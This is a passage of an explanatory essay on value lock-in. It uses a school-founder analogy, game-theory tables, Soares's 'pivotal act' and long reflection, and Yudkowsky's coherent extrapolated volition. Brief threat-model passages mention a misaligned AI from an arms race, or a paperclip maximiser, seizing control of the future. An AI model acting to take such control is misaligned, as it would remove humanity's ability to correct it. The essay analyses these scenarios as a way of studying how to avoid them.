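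The case against a rival's control can be very strong. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become global dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and more likely than an average person to torture their enemies for fun. Drift isn't as bad as that in the founder's case, though it could be worse in other cases if cruelty gave a competitive advantage. Competition might matter less in future, because if AI systems could pursue any goal equally well, no set of values would give its holders much advantage.

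Sharing power gives her less than control would, but she can bargain for the rest. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* offers a further, tentative argument for spreading power widely. If people care a little about ending poverty but more about their own projects, they can all be better off by agreeing to fund the fight against poverty together. But the majority can also use shared power badly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of rich countries' laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs. Someone who values only pleasure might see these laws as banning the best things money can buy.

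Others may accept temporary control more readily than permanent control. MacAskill cites Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, with negotiations for a permanent treaty starting after five years, and this helped persuade other countries to join. He recommends that new laws and institutions expire unless renewed, much as Thomas Jefferson proposed that constitutions expire every nineteen years. He admits that the parties might waste a lot of effort competing for influence at each renewal.

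Leaders who take control temporarily may not give it up. Once they have protected their power for a short time, they have the same reason to protect it for a bit longer. A deadline binds them only if someone else is strong enough to enforce it, so temporary control is safest when it has never been complete.

### Enough power for protection

The fear that small differences in values would ruin the future assumes that one agent has nearly all the power. Carlsmith points out that people have never all shared the same values, and that they can live together partly because checks and balances mean they don't have to find out what their neighbors would do with absolute power.

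Carlsmith doesn't think it is enough to divide power among many agents. A world divided among agents that want staples, thumbtacks and paperclips would have no dictator, but it might also have no people. If nearly all the power belongs to agents who don't care about you, they will probably treat you badly. He concludes that agents with good values need at least enough hard power to protect themselves. They don't need to rule everyone else, or to seek power in the way a paperclip maximiser would.

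The founder might reply that sharing is too dangerous. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the bandmaster will break the arrangement and take over. Sharing is then worth only 0.6 × 70, or 42. Trying to seize control first is worth 50 if the founder has an even chance of succeeding and the bandmaster wins otherwise, so on these figures she should try.

But suppose she can also pay a lawyer to tighten the rules for changing the board, which cuts the risk of a takeover to 10 per cent. If the fee counts as a loss of 5 points, sharing is then worth 0.9 × 70 − 5, or 58. That is more than trying to seize control is worth, so her fear of the bandmaster is a good reason to hire the lawyer instead.

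Whether protection takes this little power depends on how easy it is to attack. International relations scholars call a situation defense-dominant when holding territory is much easier than conquering it. Nuclear weapons can have this effect, because even a much stronger country won't invade if it expects nuclear retaliation. MacAskill thinks star systems would more likely than not be defense-dominant, since an attacker would have to cross light-years in plain view and might then hit clouds of dust at enormous speed. In such a world, small powers could protect themselves indefinitely. But if a single surprise attack could destroy any rival, being safe might require enough power to dominate, and Carlsmith's distinction would be little practical help.

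### When everyone reasons this way

The bandmaster can make the same table with the first two rows reversed. MacAskill observes that failing to lock in one's values can look "morally reckless" to every side. A democrat doesn't want to risk a later fascist takeover, and a fascist doesn't want to risk his regime falling to communism or liberal democracy.

Suppose the founder and the bandmaster can each share power or try to seize it, and either can seize it easily if the other does nothing. If both try, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 points, but the fight lowers each one's score by 20. The table gives the founder's scores, and the bandmaster's are the same with the roles reversed.

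| | He shares | He tries to seize control |
|---|---|---|
| She shares | 70 | 0 |
| She tries to seize control | 100 | 30 |

Whatever he does, she scores higher by trying to seize control, and the same is true for him. So both try to seize it and each gets 30, although each would have had 70 if they had shared. Seeing this in advance doesn't help unless each can also trust the other to hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. MacAskill sees the same structure in a race between the United States and China to build more powerful AI, because a country that slows down may fear that the other will speed up.

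A race could also leave the future to something neither party wants. The argument that a dominant institution could solve the alignment problem depends on the institution having enough time and the power to stop anyone from using less reliable systems. Parties that are still racing have neither. If one of them wins by deploying an AI system that doesn't share its goals, that system would control the future, which is the kind of outcome the party was racing to prevent.

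Winning such a race also doesn't show that the winner had good values. MacAskill sees no reason why people with the correct moral views would be more likely to win a contest of force. Someone who favors a race because good values must prevail is therefore relying on her side being stronger, and having good values doesn't make it stronger.

An agent can decline full control and still share influence over the future. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. MacAskill makes the same point about the benefits of advanced AI, saying that 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. This is true for anyone who values each extra slice less than the last. An agent that values every slice equally would be indifferent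 between the two, but it would also prefer the certain share once it accounted for the losses from fighting.

MacAskill is also fairly hopeful because countries can spy on each other and respond. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side can cooperate for as long as the other does. For example, the United States could pledge to limit how many power stations it builds each year and keep its word, and China could then do the same. But this works only while there are more rounds to come. Someone who gains permanent control never has to face retaliation, so the others have to detect the attempt and stop it before it succeeds.

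The technology that makes permanent rule possible might also help rivals keep a compromise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems to enforce an agreement and give those systems enough military power to do it. Each side could then trust the agreement without trusting the other, provided it could check the systems' goals. Such an agreement could still turn out badly if it lasted too long or ignored people who had no part in making it.

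### When the case for control would hold

The founder would have a strong reason to take control if a rival with much worse values were about to gain lasting power and she had no less drastic way to stop it. Her attempt would need a good chance of success, even allowing for the risk that it would provoke others to try the same. She would also have to be able to carry out her values faithfully once in control, and to prefer control to sharing power even after giving full weight to other people's freedom. If she meant to make her control permanent, she would need more confidence in her values than in the long-run record of people who are free to revise theirs.

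Each condition is possible, and in a real emergency several might hold at once. Suppose a paperclip maximiser were days away from seizing the world, it had no interest in bargaining, and no defense could hold it off. If the founder alone could stop it, and only by taking command of everything, she would have good reason to do so. But once she had defeated it and made sure nobody could build another, that reason would be gone, and she would need a new one to stay in command.

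## Can the future be steered without fixing today's goals?

If the founder took command to stop a paperclip maximiser and succeeded, she would have to decide what to do with her power. She could use it to install her own values, or give it up and hope that nobody builds another maximiser. Several writers want a better option, in which whoever holds such power makes the world safe and then leaves the larger decisions to a process that can improve on present values.

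### Protecting the future without deciding it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed steering the future without fixing today's goals in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He thought a small group would probably have to perform a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops anyone from destroying the world with AI. People often asked him whether a few individuals should have so much control. He answered that he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration but didn't see one, so the job would fall to whoever was able to do it. But he agreed that it would be wrong for this group to decide directly how the future goes.

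Soares wants the group to end the danger and then hand the question to "some healthy process that allows for moral growth". He wants the future to be good on its own terms, rather than by the standards of one company or nation, or even of everyone now alive, because we wouldn't want to live under values the Romans had locked in. He thinks much of the problem disappears if the group makes no lasting decisions until the danger is over, and then takes its time.

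He therefore accepts a temporary version of step 3 but rejects the permanent one. He is hopeful that the group would give up its power, because he thinks people competent and sane enough to survive the danger tend to be willing to give it up. He adds that all the serious researchers he knows of are trying not to impose their own values. But these are one man's impressions of a small field, and the plan would fail if someone less scrupulous gained that power first.

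Haydn Belfield, commenting on Soares's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it dangerous to plan for a pivotal act at all. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that AI might go from matching the best human scientists to far surpassing them in one to five years, so governments would not have decades to build new institutions. Belfield pointed out that treaties can take much less time. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. He conceded that governments were not leading AI research, which makes the comparison less exact. But if such an agreement is possible, nobody has to seize power to end the danger.

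Somebody would still have to decide what comes afterwards. Soares refers to the "long reflection", which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in *The Precipice* and MacAskill has also supported. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything it couldn't undo. Soares would prefer a short reflection if that were enough. He thinks it might take little calendar time if digital copies of human minds, or AI systems with the right goals, did much of the thinking.

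During a long reflection, real people would argue and could reach conclusions that nobody had predicted. But somebody would have to keep the peace and stop impatient groups from acting early, and Hanson's warning about powerful regulators would apply to whoever did this. Somebody would also have to judge when the reflection was complete. If the founder had that job, she might declare it complete as soon as the trustees came to favor the violin.

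### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to predict where reflection would lead. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed giving this task to a superintelligent AI, assuming that its makers had learned how to give it any goal they liked. He presented the idea as unfinished, changed part of it within two days, and said he might drop it altogether the following year.

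Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. To extrapolate Fred's volition is to work out what he would choose if he were different in certain ways, of which Yudkowsky lists four.

| People as they would be if they... | What changes | Example |
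|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Their factual beliefs are correct | Fred asks for box B |
| "thought faster" | They have more time and ability to think | Someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana finds a simple one |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | They lose motives they disown | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it |
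| "had grown up farther together" | They have influenced one another for longer | Fred's views develop in company, not alone in a padded cell |

The AI would then act only on wishes that these improved versions of people share. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article on the proposal, illustrates this with paperclips and pizza. Nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People would probably still disagree about pizza toppings, so it should let them choose their own.

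Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people could outweigh a mild and confused one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement before making something happen than before preventing it. For example, he thought an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't now understand, was a poor reason to fill people's lives with it, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to shut down safely instead of guessing.

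The last part of the proposal applies the procedure to itself. The AI would extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to, and could rewrite or replace the procedure if they would want that. Yudkowsky therefore describes the procedure as a starting point for finding out what people would like to have instead. They might choose a constitution, a different kind of AI, or no such machine at all, in which case the AI would switch itself off.

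### Why not install one's own values?

A programmer who could give the AI any goal might give it her own. Yudkowsky objects that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". This is an argument about authority, so a programmer who cared only about results could ignore it. But he also gives two reasons that should trouble even her.

He has two worries about giving an AI a list of ten principles to follow. The list may leave out important values, so an AI that followed it faithfully might keep people from harm by taking away their liberty. Some of the principles may also be wrong, and he complains that other proposals for the morality of AI provided no way out in that case.

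Yudkowsky also considers Dennis, who objects to counting everyone's wishes because he thinks fairness means that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks what a completely selfish person should advise the programmers to do about such claims. She would like them to put her own name in place of Dennis's, but if she can't persuade them, the best general rule she can recommend is to ignore all such claims. So even if Dennis keeps his view of fairness, he has no argument that would lead anyone else to support him.

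Soares guesses that extrapolating his wishes alone would lead to nearly the same future as extrapolating everyone's, because he cares about fairness and about humanity's ability to choose for itself. If he is right, he loses almost nothing by including everyone. If he is wrong, other people would have good reason to object to a future based on his wishes alone. Either way, someone with his values should include them.

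### No procedure is neutral

The main objection came from a commenter on Soares's post. The commenter thought Soares wanted to avoid imposing any particular morals by handing control to a neutral procedure, and replied, "There is no neutral procedure." The commenter argued that values can develop in many ways, most of them bad, and that whoever picks a good one has to use their own values to recognise it. The commenter didn't regard this as a disaster, and thought people should choose a procedure they think is good and admit that the choice reflects what they care about.

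The choice of whom to include depends on values. Yudkowsky's proposal counts every living human. A reader of the Arbital article listed alternatives: counting every creature whose wishes the AI could extrapolate, weighting people by their present influence, counting everyone who has ever lived, or counting future generations. At the founder's school, these rules might give the decision to this year's parents, the richest donors, all past pupils, or the pupils of the next century, and each group might pick a different instrument.

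Arbital defends leaving animals out of the extrapolation. If people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will reflect that anyway, whereas counting the animals' own wishes from the start might build in a mistake. The article acknowledges that the same reasoning would support extrapolating only the programmers and trusting them to care about everyone else. It replies that living people are an obvious group to agree on, and that they can protest or withdraw support if left out, while animals and the dead can't. Young children and isolated tribes can't protest effectively either, but the article includes them, largely because ignoring them would be unkind. Kindness and avoiding conflict are both good reasons to include people, but they may lead to different conclusions about those who haven't been born yet.

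The programmers would also have to decide what counts as an improvement in someone's thinking. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a sound argument might change a person's mind, but so might a rotating pattern on a screen that disrupts the brain. The procedure should count only the first kind of change, so it needs a standard for telling them apart. The article suggests basing that standard on what people would now endorse, which gives today's values a role even in a procedure designed to get beyond them.

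Someone must also decide how far to extrapolate a person's wishes. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would readily accept that he wants box B. He might need years of education to accept other conclusions, and might find some incomprehensible. Stopping early keeps more of Fred's prejudices, but continuing too long may mean consulting someone he wouldn't recognise. Asking Fred where to stop doesn't settle the matter, because he might give a different answer after ten years of education.

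Technical details can matter just as much. One way to combine people's wishes is to have representatives bargain on their behalf, with a randomly chosen person becoming dictator if they fail to agree. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in this method. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other possible dictator would create heaven, the lottery would be worth this much to the other 99 per cent:

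0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

That is slightly worse than nothing. The cruel minority could therefore demand the whole future in return for not creating hell, and the others would have reason to accept. In this case, the seemingly neutral rule of giving everyone an equal chance gives almost all the bargaining power to the worst people. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the method.

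A defender of Soares replied that Soares wanted a procedure that doesn't favor the values of whoever happens to control the AI, not one free of human values. The defender expected few arbitrary choices to affect the most important moral questions, because on reflection people would largely agree about whether slavery is wrong, even if they disagreed about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. That expectation depends on people's values converging, which is doubtful, but the reply does correct the objection's account of what Soares wanted.

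Another participant asked why the commenter was so sure that moral realism is false. Some realists think that goodness is a pattern in the world, which people can investigate much as zoologists investigate tigers. If so, there might be a method of moral inquiry as neutral as the methods of science. The commenter answered that people could keep using the word "good" in slightly different ways, however much they learned, and added that even if those uses lay close together, nothing would make the center of the cluster the most moral point. A realist can reply that people used the word "water" long before they knew what water was. Even with a neutral method, people would still have to decide who may act on its results and how sure they must be first.

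### How much a procedure settles

All procedures express values, but some impose much less than others. The founder chose an unamendable charter because she loves the violin. If she respects argument, she might instead choose a rule that lets two-thirds of the trustees change the instrument after a year of public hearings. The charter commits the school to the violin forever, so hardly anyone but a lover of the violin could accept it. Even the bandmaster could accept the rule, because it gives him a chance to persuade people.

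Arbital compares this to a dispute between two scientists whose estimates of the mass of an electron differ by a factor of a million. Each would object to a machine that took the other's figure as true, and neither would be happy with a figure in between. But they could agree to build a machine that works out the mass from the evidence.

People can agree on a method more easily before they know the result. In another of Arbital's examples, the ancient Greeks build an AI to carry out Yudkowsky's procedure, look at the future it has chosen, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they can override the result, they may lock in their own values. If they refuse on principle to look, they may miss a technical error that turns the world into paperclips. One suggested compromise would let one person look at the result and say only "proceed" or "stop".

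A harder case arises if most of humanity would still want something terrible on reflection. Arbital gives the example of 90 per cent of people choosing a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. It suggests that the AI should reject the result for everyone if it conflicts with the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. The AI would then repeat the procedure without the parts of anyone's extrapolated wishes that would lead to disregard for other people if given unchecked power. If the second result also conflicted with the contributors' extrapolated wishes, the AI would shut down.

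Contributors could only block a future under this scheme, so they would have far less power than a dictator. They would still have more than anyone else, which Yudkowsky had said programmers don't deserve. Their wish for a veto is understandable, since few people would knowingly help build a world of slaves. The example shows that a widely acceptable procedure can still produce an appalling result, and that guarding against that result makes the procedure less equal.

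What people accept can also differ from what they would accept if they were wiser. Yudkowsky warns against confusing the two in ordinary life. According to him, if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, a friend who wants to help him should respect that, and we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligent AI, which could predict people far better than a politician can. But Fred would be in much the same position with either, because something powerful would be overruling him in the name of a wiser version of himself that he doesn't know. A long reflection is slower, but it at least lets Fred change his own mind.

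### The same problem one level up

The founder might now stop claiming that the violin is the perfect instrument and claim instead that her rule about hearings is the perfect rule. No replacement would be an improvement by the standard she used to design the rule, so she would have reason to make it permanent. She would be repeating the four steps with a procedure in place of a goal.

Passing its own test is no better evidence for a procedure than it is for a goal. Arbital gives the example of a rule that says to adopt whichever method of deciding what is right would lead to the most paperclips. Someone applying this rule could easily end up choosing the same rule. Participants in a hearing could also approve of using hearings to decide what is right if only people who liked hearings attended.

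Yudkowsky's proposal does better than a fixed rule because it can rank a replacement above itself. But the original version would still judge the replacements. He admits that different starting versions might lead to different end points, each acceptable by its own standards. In that case, the programmers would have a large influence even if the final procedure looked nothing like theirs. He hopes the AI could compare the alternatives and find that one clearly stood out, but it would need a standard for that comparison too.

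A mistake in a procedure doesn't have to last if people can change the procedure even when its own verdict is favorable. For example, the trustees might decide that the hearings have become a sham, although every hearing on the subject has concluded that they work well. If the trustees can act on that judgement, they can correct a mistake in the founder's rule, but if they need a hearing to agree, the rule can entrench the mistake just as the unamendable charter could. Adding a rule for judging the rules, and then another for judging that one, doesn't solve this problem, because every rule needs a standard and people must begin somewhere.

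### Keeping an arrangement open to correction

Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty with his own proposal. He had wanted the AI's influence to depend on how far people agreed, which would have forced them to compromise. Two days later he saw that people might never be able to get rid of this rule, because they would have to compromise even on how to remove it. He concluded that a starting procedure should not contain "one-way steps".

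The same advice applies to smaller decisions. If the trustees want to try swimming, they can rent a pool for a year before they dig up the concert hall. If a step can't be undone, they have reason to ask for stronger evidence first, since they can't use what they learn later.

MacAskill recommends expiry dates for new laws, which would remove rules that hardly anyone believes in but nobody has bothered to repeal. Expiry dates could also put good rules at risk, so they suit rules that people can easily re-enact. They are much less suitable for a ban on beating pupils, because pupils might suffer while the trustees argued about renewal.

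Since a deadline needs someone to enforce it, power over the school has to be held by several groups that can refuse to cooperate with the chairman, such as parents who can take their children elsewhere and a court he doesn't control. These groups also need to hear about mistakes. A teacher who thinks the school is harming its pupils must be able to say so without losing her job, and the chairman must not control which teachers the trustees hear from.

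The last requirement is a workable way to change the rules for making changes. Suppose the school has nine trustees. Each has a 90 per cent chance of voting for a change that would really be an improvement, and a 30 per cent chance of voting for a harmful one by mistake. If they vote independently, the chance that a proposal passes depends on the number of votes required:

| Votes required | Chance that an improvement passes | Chance that a harmful change passes |
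|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 99.9% | 9.9% |
| 7 of 9 | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| 9 of 9 | 38.7% | 0.002% |

Requiring seven of the nine votes blocks nearly all the harmful changes but few of the improvements, while requiring all nine would block most of the improvements too. Real trustees talk to one another and share prejudices, so they would make the same mistakes more often than one would expect from these figures.

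The trustees also need a rule for changing the number of votes required. If five votes were enough, the requirement of seven would offer little protection, because any five trustees could lower it and then pass what they liked. If all nine votes were needed, one trustee could keep a bad rule in place against the wishes of the other eight. Requiring seven votes to change the seven-vote rule avoids both problems and leaves later trustees a realistic chance of replacing the founder's whole system.

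A forum user called quinn, commenting on Soares's post, argued that the danger of lock-in obliges people to fight against bad futures without fighting for any particular good one. But quinn admitted that a future left open could contain torture. The offer quinn most dreads is a button that would end all suffering but lock in quinn's own opinions about what makes a life go well.

The founder can reduce this conflict by making some rules harder to change than others. She could let seven of the nine trustees change the instrument but require all nine to agree before beating the pupils was permitted. On the figures in the table, a proposal to allow beating would pass about once in 50,000 votes. If someone proposed it every year for a thousand years, it would still have about a 2 per cent chance of passing at least once. She could remove even that risk by making the ban unamendable. But if she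 had worded the ban badly and it allowed some cruelty she had never thought of, no later trustee could correct it.
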